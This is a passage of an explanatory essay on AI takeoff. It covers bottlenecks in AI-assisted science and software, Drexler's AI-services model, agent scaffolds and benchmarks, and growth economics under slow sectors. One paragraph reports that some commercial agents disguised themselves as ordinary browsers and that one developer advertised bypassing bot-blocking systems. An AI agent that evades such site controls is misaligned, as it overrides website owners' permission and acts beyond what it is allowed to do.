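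An OpenAI study covered 1,819 researchers and included a survey of 251 scientists, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). The scientists said ChatGPT helped them complete research tasks almost twice as fast, and that programming tasks would take about three times as long without it. But about 45% had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The participants had chosen to join an OpenAI programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

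If AI doubles a scientist's speed on tasks that used to take 14 hours of a 40-hour week, and the rest of the week is unaffected, the same work takes 33 hours. The scientist can then do about 21% more in a full week. A large speedup on some tasks can therefore be a modest gain overall, and time spent checking AI's answers would reduce that gain further.

Laboratory work has changed least. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group. Of those leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reports, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material.

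Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, reports research suggesting that AI helps individual scientists make advances but may help their fields much less. This may be because AI leads scientists towards the same popular topics, a possibility specialists raised about the OpenAI study. Several laboratories might then each save time on work that only one of them needed to do.

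### Whether the slow steps will catch up

Much of this evidence comes from the first year or two of widespread use of AI agents. The slow steps may be lasting limits on the whole process, or companies and laboratories may not have had time to automate them yet.

The business software company's experience supports the second possibility. Within a year, the share of its pull requests reviewed with AI rose from about a fifth to most of them, and the company found no sudden drop in quality. Anthropic's figure for work with only high-level supervision also rose from 1% to 26% in five months. iXBT reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI in October 2026, expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

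In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people have largely automated the step of checking results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the programming language Lean can verify a proof automatically, which makes AI's results much easier to check. The paper predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove such bottlenecks. In medicine, AI might find suitable patients for a clinical trial more quickly by searching their records, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the treatment worked.

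The figures for software releases are less encouraging. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%, so the percentage gain in releases was about a quarter of the gain in commits. With all three generations of tools, it was only a sixth. If better AI had already been removing the later bottlenecks, a larger share of the gain should have reached releases. But many of the newest agents had only been available for a short time, and some were designed mainly to write code.

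Some of these delays will probably last longer than others. Code review looks the most temporary, because a company can change its own rules and run automated reviews as soon as they are good enough. Experiments on living things will probably remain slow for longer, even if robots prepare the samples. App developers also cannot increase the public's interest in new apps by automating their own work. This matters for takeoff because a company may speed up its own research long before it can speed up medicine or the use of its products.

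The table lists some results that would help to distinguish a temporary delay from a lasting limit.

| What to measure | If the delay is temporary | If the limit is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in releases compared with gain in commits | Gets closer to the gain in commits | Remains much smaller |
| Serious faults a year after AI-only review | No more common than after human review | More common, so companies bring people back |
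| Time from a hypothesis to a test result | Falls as laboratories automate | Hardly changes |
| AI progress after allowing for extra computing power | Speeds up as AI takes over more work | Continues at the old rate |

Companies could collect some of this information quite easily. A software company could randomly assign similar pull requests to AI alone or to AI and a person, then record faults for a year. Random assignment would solve a problem that He and colleagues could not, which is that engineers may have labelled safer changes as AI-written. Anthropic is already running an experiment that gives social scientists access to Claude Code, its coding agent, as part of a study that began with a survey of 1,260 researchers.

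For AI research, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers. This would also improve estimates of the returns to research effort. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, has also suggested watching for research teams that ask for more use of Argon instead of more raw chips. A team that did so regularly would show that it found AI labour scarcer than experiments. If teams began asking for chips again, experiments would probably have become the slower step.

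## AI services and agents supplied by many developers

A company that speeds up its own work with AI still has to wait for its customers and suppliers, but the wait is shorter if they use AI too. If each organisation's improvements also help the others, the whole group could accelerate even though no member controls much of it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to develop in roughly this way and called the result Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that does a limited task for a client, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. No single service could do everything, but a large enough collection could do any mental work that people do, including creating new services. Many people expect that breadth from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they usually picture as one system.

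The blogger Scott Alexander compares the idea to physical machines in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report. Evolution produced one human body that must run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job far better than a person can.

### Recursive improvement without a self-improving system

AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips. Drexler points out that none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too, so developers can automate research one task at a time. By 2017, researchers had built programs that searched for better network designs and training rules, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

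AI improvement can be recursive without any system rewriting itself. Suppose one company sells a service that finds weaknesses in training methods, a second sells one that proposes fixes, and a third sells one that tests them. A successful fix leads to better models, which all three companies use to improve their services, so the next fix comes sooner.

Drexler also distinguishes developing a service from using it. A translation program does not need to be able to do AI research, and its developer can use far more computing power to build it than any one translation requires. The developer of a self-driving car can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, then send the improved software to every car.

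He did not think human supervision had to slow this down much. A better algorithm has no effect on the outside world until someone uses it, so he thought people could supervise basic research without approving every step. They would guide the applications more closely. This is less reassuring if the AI systems doing the research might be untrustworthy, because someone would then have to check the algorithms too.

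In Alexander's review, human researchers still have to combine the services' insights. But in his report, Drexler expects AI to take over nearly all research tasks, at a pace with "no obvious limits". He disagrees with Good and Bostrom much more about what kind of system would improve than about how fast it would improve.

Yudkowsky's *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to, helps explain how a group of developers could take off when no member could alone. Suppose 20 developers each produce 5% of the progress they all use, and each improvement could lead to another twice as large. If they share everything, the group's *k* is 2 and progress accelerates. A developer that cut itself off would have a *k* of only 0.1, so its self-improvement would quickly fade.

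Partial sharing falls in between. If *s* is each developer's in-house share, *K* is the strength of the loop with full sharing, and *q* is the fraction of each improvement's benefit that reaches the other developers, then

$$k = K\left[s + q(1 - s)\right].$$

With these numbers, the group's loop sustains itself only if *q* is at least 47%. If most developers became secretive, they could stop the shared takeoff without starting one of their own. A single developer could hide its own improvements while still using everyone else's, but it would gain an advantage only in the 5% that it produces.

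Drexler thought the world's total AI capacity would greatly exceed that of any one system, but he also warned that fast progress driven by proprietary tools could put a leader far ahead of its competitors.

### Whether one integrated agent would win

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He doubted that the services would stay competitive after that.

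Many tasks do not divide cleanly among separate services. When Ngo wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need those abilities, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly.

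Ngo's other main argument comes from machine learning. Researchers used to divide a problem such as translation into stages and design each stage by hand. They often got better results from end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole task and works out its own intermediate steps. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might have separate modules. He objects to assuming that people should decide what each module does, because he thinks we are not smart enough to know the best arrangement.

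In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quotes a similar prediction by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah expected services to come first, since structured systems are usually available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought that a single integrated agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would pursue self-improvement harder.

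This matters for takeoff because the developer of an integrated agent would own most of the components it needed to improve and would not have to wait for other companies to upgrade their services.

Hanson's answer comes from the economics of firms. Being larger makes a firm more efficient only in some circumstances, so most scholars now reject Marx and Engels's prediction that companies would merge until a few giants ran everything. A firm tends to make things itself if they need tight coordination with its main decisions, or if it would be hard to write a contract for them. Otherwise it does better to buy them. For example, a restaurant plans its own menu but buys its electricity.

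The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent. Its planning and its memory of a conversation constantly affect each other, so it makes sense for one developer to build both. Payments and weather forecasts have simple interfaces, so the agent can get them from outside. Even if Ngo is right that some tasks belong together, others may not.

However, Hanson's evidence comes from organisations made of people, and AI may change the cost of coordination. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. A firm staffed by AI might therefore grow much larger before it became too hard to manage. AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries. Whether firms grow or shrink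 depends on whether the cost of coordinating work inside a firm falls faster than the cost of buying it from outside, and there is little evidence about that yet.

### One model inside many services

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Alexander wrote in 2019 that nobody had a reason to build one AI that both translated languages and played Go. Today a single model can translate, write programs and summarise contracts, and companies adapt it to particular jobs with instructions, tools or a little extra training. Ngo and Shah were largely right about this component. But most companies that sell AI services do not own such a model, so the services still come from many suppliers.

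Sharing one model across many tasks changes when those tasks are automated. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and building a separate AI for each costs $10 billion. Spending $50 billion automates five tasks, and spending $110 billion automates 11. Suppose instead that a general model costs $100 billion to build and $0.1 billion to adapt to each task. Spending $50 billion then automates no tasks, but spending $110 billion automates all 100.

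These invented numbers describe an extreme case, since real models become more general in stages and are useful long before they can do everything. But they are relevant to Hanson's belief that progress comes mostly in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also said that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance. General-purpose models are a good candidate for such an example, though each generation has also depended on many smaller improvements.

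*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. The table shows who supplied their main parts.

| Part | Usual supplier | What the index found |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini |
| Scaffold | The company selling the agent | 23 products were fully closed, and 7 had a public framework or scaffold |
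| Connectors to tools | Many companies, often using a shared standard | 20 agents supported the Model Context Protocol |
| Websites and business software | Companies that may have no agreement with the agent's developer | Every developer had limited control over outside tools |
| Business data and settings | The customer | Customers often decided what an agent could do and when it should ask for approval |

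Agents commonly connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A toolmaker can support the protocol once instead of building a separate connection for each agent. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different companies, which makes it easier to switch when one model falls behind the others.

OpenAI controls the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and provides templates that customers fill in. When OpenAI improves its model, HubSpot can offer a better product without doing any of the research, but OpenAI's price increases and outages also affect HubSpot.

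An upgrade to a shared model can therefore improve thousands of services within days, but it does not improve everything those services use. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row, of which 15 depend on its model and 5 on other companies' tools. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time. A new model that raises the success rate of its 15 steps to 99% would raise the job's success rate to about 67%. Even a perfect model could raise it only to 77%, unless the agent found a way around the unreliable tools or their owners fixed them.

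Permission can be harder to get around than a faulty tool. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can act on other companies' sites. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A more capable model might use Amazon's site better, but it would not give Perplexity permission to use it. Some developers try to avoid asking for permission. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, and the developer of one, Browser Use, advertised its ability to bypass systems that block bots. Website owners can respond with stricter checks, so avoiding detection does not reliably remove the bottleneck.

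### How much a better model helps by itself

Several studies have changed the model while keeping the same scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares results on coding tasks. With one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With a simpler scaffold, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. In each case the new model roughly halved the number of failures, and the scaffold's maintainers did not have to invent anything.

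Changing the scaffold can matter nearly as much when the model is weak. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Opus 4 and 4.5. This suggests that stronger models depend less on the software around them, although the second comparison covers fewer scaffolds and combines two models.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an existing coding benchmark, because many had graded correct answers as wrong or were otherwise faulty. They then tested three models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks.

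| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models but changed the weakest one's score by 7.5 points. Across all runs, the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in success as the choice of scaffold. Both effects were small compared with differences between tasks and between repeated attempts. The stronger models had little room to improve, which would make any scaffold look less important.

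Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. If computing power is scarce, halving the tokens allows twice as many agents to work at once, so a company without its own model can still make a valuable improvement. But GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens in every scaffold, so the saving may not carry over to other models.

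Other evidence suggests that the scaffold matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold made for software engineering and 34% with a general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. All three scaffolds in Dan and colleagues' comparison were suitable for coding, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Once a scaffold gives the model the tools it needs, further changes may add little, but a poor choice of scaffold can waste most of a strong model's ability.

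*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 out of 1 counted as a pass, better models' results varied less between scaffolds (the correlation between model performance and variation was −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, so better models were no less sensitive to the scaffold. A strong model may be able to do most of a job in almost any scaffold but still need the right tools to finish it exactly, which matters most to a business that cannot use a nearly correct invoice.

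These results mostly concern coding, where an agent can do nearly everything on one computer. An agent that books travel or manages stock must use more outside systems. A better model alone will probably help such agents less, but few studies have measured this.

### General ability from groups of narrower agents

A group of agents can also improve when someone finds a better way to combine them. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "patchwork AGI" for a group that could do everything people can do, and think that general intelligence might first appear in this form. For example, a group of agents might write a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. One agent asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then writes up the results.

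They give an economic reason for expecting such groups. The most capable model is too expensive for many tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. If developers keep making specialised agents to meet this demand, much of the progress may come from systems that send each task to the right agent.

Connections between agents become more valuable as the number of agents grows. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. Most of these pairs would be useless. But a system that was good at finding useful combinations could suddenly raise the group's abilities without any improvement in the agents themselves, even if its developer controlled only a tiny part of the group.

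Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace of change to depend on how hard it is for businesses to connect agents and reorganise work around them. They compare this with the slow spread of electricity. If common standards remove most of the difficulty, the change could be very fast. In 2025, only six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index supported Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different developers work together, and all six were business products.

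Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment in which a group of agents reached general ability. The hypothesis also relies on the weaknesses of individual models in 2025, when most could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than about three hours. If that limit doubled every 131 days, the rate in Tadepalli's calculation, three hours would become about 20 within a year. As single models learn to do longer and more varied jobs, a group has fewer gaps to fill. Cost, private data and access to particular tools would still give developers reasons to combine agents.

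A patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group as a weaker form of AGI if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. Those people could limit its speed, as reviewers limit the speed of software companies.

### How far ahead the leaders are

If rivals can buy or copy each improvement, a fast rise will be system-wide. Openly released models are a good test because anyone with suitable computers can download them, change them and build services on them without depending on the original developer. In October 2026 Dan and colleagues tested three such models alongside closed ones. They reported results separately for 51 hard tasks, chosen partly because several kinds of model had failed on them. The table compares the two strongest open models with three leading closed ones. The third open model, Inkling, was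 well behind, scoring 89.9% on all the tasks and 56.9% on the hard ones.

| Model | Developer | Openly released | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | No | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | No | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Yes | 95.6% | 84.3% |

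Kimi K3 came close to the leaders and solved slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. This does not show that Kimi is the better model, because the difference is small and Kimi ran at its highest effort setting while Astra did not. No developer in the table had an ability at this kind of programming that the others lacked.

The gap might feel larger to a user than the percentages suggest. Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks and Kimi K3 failed about 16. If a project needed 50 such tasks in a row and failures were independent, Opus 5 would finish without an error about 74% of the time and Kimi K3 about 28%. The difference would be smaller if the agents could notice and correct their mistakes.

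The best models get almost everything on the benchmark right, so it cannot measure how much further ahead they might be on harder work. The hard tasks do not reliably separate the top four systems either. All the tasks come from public code that existed before the models, so some models may have learned the answers in training.

Access to a model also does not give users the ability to make the next one. HubSpot's customers benefit when OpenAI releases a better model, but they do not learn how OpenAI trained it. The services could all improve together while the research behind them stayed inside a few companies. An open model spreads more of the ability because other developers can study and retrain it, but they still need chips, data and experience to produce a successor.

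A model developer that wanted to pull ahead could keep its best model for its own research. It would lose some sales, and customers who can switch between models might leave for a rival, but this could be worthwhile if the private model sped up research enough. Scores for released models would not reveal such a lead. Developers could make it visible by reporting when they start using each model internally and when they release it, and outsiders could then measure how long an open model takes to match it. If either delay grew, that would be an early sign that developers were keeping the gains to themselves.

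## A whole economy with slow sectors

In the earlier cases, chip factories, power stations, hospitals and app users limited a developer from outside. In a whole economy they are part of the system, but no single organization controls most of them. Even Walmart's sales are worth only about 2% of American GDP, and other companies make nearly everything it sells. A takeoff on this scale would almost certainly be system-wide. Its speed would depend on how much total output can grow while some sectors improve quickly and others hardly at all.

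### One weak step and one weak supplier

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model after the seal in 1993. In the O-ring model, making a product takes several steps, and a worker's quality *q* is the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's step. Expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

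$$Y \propto q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Suppose an item would be worth $1,000 if everyone did perfect work. Nine workers have a quality of 0.9 and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, so the average item is worth $194. If machines do the first nine steps perfectly, the average item is worth $500, and no further improvement in those steps can raise its value. Perfecting the tenth step would have added $194 before the machines arrived, and now it would add $500. The tenth step is therefore a bottleneck in the model, but the reward for removing it grows as the other steps improve, as in the cotton industry.

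*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) traces the same mechanism to a 1957 paper by the physicist William Shockley about why some researchers produce far more than others. Shockley reasoned that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result. A researcher 50% better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would produce about 25 times as much, and one twice as good at only four of them would produce 16 times as much.

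The economist Charles Jones extended the idea to supply chains in a 2011 paper on why some countries are so poor. If electricity is unreliable, banks and construction companies produce less. That makes it harder to finance and build power stations, so electricity stays unreliable. Supply chains also spread improvements. If businesses spend half their revenue on goods from other businesses, a 1% productivity gain in every sector raises output by 1% directly, by another 0.5% because those goods are more plentiful, then by 0.25%, and so on to a total of 2%. Hidalgo and Stojkoski explain that these multipliers can be large, but that a shortage of a few inputs can still hold a country back.

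### What one sector adds to the total

Most improvements do not reach every sector equally. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up uneven ones. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one sector raises total output in proportion to the sector's sales relative to GDP:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda\,\Delta \ln A, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{sector's sales}}{\text{GDP}}$$

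Here *Y* is total output and *A* is the sector's productivity. λ includes sales to other businesses, so Hulten's theorem already accounts for the supply chain. Doubling productivity in a sector with sales equal to 2% of GDP raises total output by about 1.4% (0.02 × ln 2).

The theorem is a first approximation and can be badly wrong for large changes. American electricity companies and Walmart both have sales of very roughly 2% of GDP, so the theorem implies that a small loss of productivity in either would be equally harmful. But if Walmart closed, shoppers could go elsewhere, whereas most of the economy would stop without electricity.

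David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi added the next term of the approximation in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019):

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda\,\Delta \ln A + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln A}\,(\Delta \ln A)^2$$

The extra term depends on how the sector's share of sales changes as the sector becomes more productive. If its product is a poor substitute for others, customers spend a smaller share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement adds less. The table shows the exact gains for a 2% sector in a simple economy where workers can move freely between sectors.

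| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity doubles | Productivity rises tenfold | Productivity rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 (Hulten's formula is exact) | 1.4% | 4.7% | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18% | no ceiling |

Poor substitutes also make losses worse. At an elasticity of 0.3, cutting the sector's productivity to a tenth of its original level reduces total output by about 10%, while Hulten's formula gives 4.5%. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the 1970s oil shocks. They also estimated that the growing weight of slow sectors reduced the total rise in American productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

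### Why growth can fall towards the pace of the slow sectors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. As the automated tasks get cheaper, their share of spending falls. The economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s using live music. A string quartet still needs four players, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

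Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector whose productivity grows by 10% a year, and half to one whose productivity grows by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.3 and workers can move, the economy develops as follows.

| Years from the start | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% a year |
| 20 | 23% | 3.1% a year |
| 40 | 8% | 1.8% a year |
| 60 | 3% | 1.2% a year |

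The fast sector never slows down, but its share of spending becomes so small that it hardly affects overall growth. Similarly, American farms are far more productive than they were in 1900 but now produce only about 1% of GDP.

The result is different if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Each newly automated task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, while falling machine prices reduce it. Aghion and his co-authors show that the two effects can balance, so growth stays steady for a long time while automation continues. This could explain why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. In their model, growth can become explosive if AI takes over all tasks in both production and research.

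Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The share fell even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, which is what we would expect with an elasticity below 1. But the rise in the 1990s shows that the share can also grow for a time, perhaps when businesses find enough new uses for computers. If AI is now creating uses faster than it makes computing cheaper, the share should start rising again.

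### From past automation to two futures

Jones and Tonetti wanted to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so they had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

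With an assumed elasticity of 0.3, these figures imply that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Multiplied by capital's 35% share of income, this difference accounts for essentially all the growth in total factor productivity, which averaged 1.2% a year. But if businesses had kept the 1950 division of tasks between people and machines, and used better machines only for the tasks already automated, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

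The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum difference between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Setting the elasticity to 0.1 lowers the 87% figure to 57%.

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which machines automate research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The first projection assumes that machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

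| | AI continues past automation | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |
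| Total feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Φ measures how strongly ideas lead to more output and further ideas. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, it moves towards a steady rate of

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1 - \Phi},$$

where *n* is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. At 0.95 the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, but it would approach that rate very slowly. At 0.90 the eventual rate would be 9%. A small error in Φ therefore changes the distant future enormously and the next few decades very little. The same is true of whether people will always have to do some tasks. In the first projection, an economy in which 3% of tasks can never be automated follows almost the same path for 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything.

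Jones and Tonetti also work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stayed the same. Software is about 2% of GDP, and infinite productivity there would raise output by only about 0.9% at an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all the thinking work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by about 18% at the same elasticity and 50% at 0.5, and it would more than triple at 0.75.

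These figures hold the amount of work on all other tasks fixed, as if the people and equipment that AI replaces produced nothing. If those people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output on those tasks would rise by half, and the 18% gain would become nearly 80%. With the same reallocation, the gain from infinitely productive software would be 2.9%, as in the earlier table. Programmers cannot quickly become electricians, and much office equipment would be useless on a building site, so the true gain probably lies between the figures with and without reallocation and grows as people retrain.

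The projections have already changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a later version with an elasticity of 0.2, in which growth in the computer case reaches 13% by 2040. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk based partly on the model, Jones still concludes that growth could explode, but only slowly. He compares this to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since an early desert race in 2005.

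### If AI reaches the slow tasks too

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Their critics can accept that weak links exist and still argue that AI will soon be able to do the work that now limits everything else.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that robots will make the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks irrelevant once no essential task needs a person. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, shortages of things like energy would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything, so Bayesian Investor's disagreement with them is mainly about timing.

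The case for 2030 is not very strong. It relies on METR's finding that AI can do increasingly long software tasks, and on the claim that this trend will carry over to physical work. Some robots have learned to handle objects skilfully, but a robot that can fold a shirt may still be far from one that can rewire an old house.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which physical work stays slow for much longer. Moravec's paradox is that walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than playing chess or solving equations, while the opposite is true for people. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of mental work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, AI can take over all the mental work in the example after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

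The 92-year figure depends mostly on the assumed growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If the computing power in Bara's example effectively tripled each year, the physical work would take 17 years to automate. Neither figure is a forecast, because robots also need motors, hands and batteries, which could take longer to produce than the software.

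Automation could also transform research before it reached most physical jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total thinking work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the total that people can do. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI did a large share of research, total effort would start growing much faster. The paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics. The effect on GDP is a separate question, since someone still has to build and use the new inventions.

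A more general argument for explosive growth begins with the supply of workers. A company can use its profits to buy more machines but not to produce more people. If AI and robots could do any job, profits could also pay for more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines this possibility in standard growth models, where doubling the machines and workers doubles output even with the same technology. But more workers also mean more research, so technology improves and output more than doubles. Reinvesting that output makes the next doubling faster. The paper finds that growth could explode even without these increasing returns, in models where technology improves for reasons outside the economy.

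Growth can become explosive even if the last human tasks disappear slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data generated by production. When machines eventually take over all tasks in the model, the share that people do shrinks more and more slowly. Growth still becomes explosive once businesses can keep adding capital, although wages stagnate.

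### Feedback from one sector to another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors at once. They include technological feedback, where better technology in one sector can speed up research in another, and economic feedback, where higher output can pay for more research in all sectors. Diminishing returns work against both. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

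A simplified example with two sectors makes the condition easier to see. Suppose that, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further *a*% improvement in software and *b*% in hardware. A 1% improvement in hardware leads to *c*% in software and *d*% in hardware. If *a* and *d* are both below 1, neither sector can take off alone. Together they accelerate if

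$$bc > (1 - a)(1 - d).$$

For instance, let *a* and *d* be 0.6 and *b* and *c* be 0.5. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.16. If both sectors improve by 1%, each then improves by a further 1.1% (0.6% from its own progress and 0.5% from the other's), and the gains keep growing. This acceleration depends on progress in the slower sector also helping the faster one. If better hardware did nothing for software, *c* would be 0 and there would be no acceleration, however much software helped hardware.

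Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

That is a striking result for such limited automation outside software, but the six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which has not happened yet. Growth also could not become infinite, because each round has the minimum length that Ord described. Some rounds are long because they require physical investment. Jones and Tonetti start with a stock of buildings and machines worth 2.5 years of output and assume that a fifth of output goes into investment. At that rate, it would take 12.5 years to produce as much again. Businesses could invest more, and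 AI could make machines cheaper, but a six-year explosion would need one or both to happen quickly.

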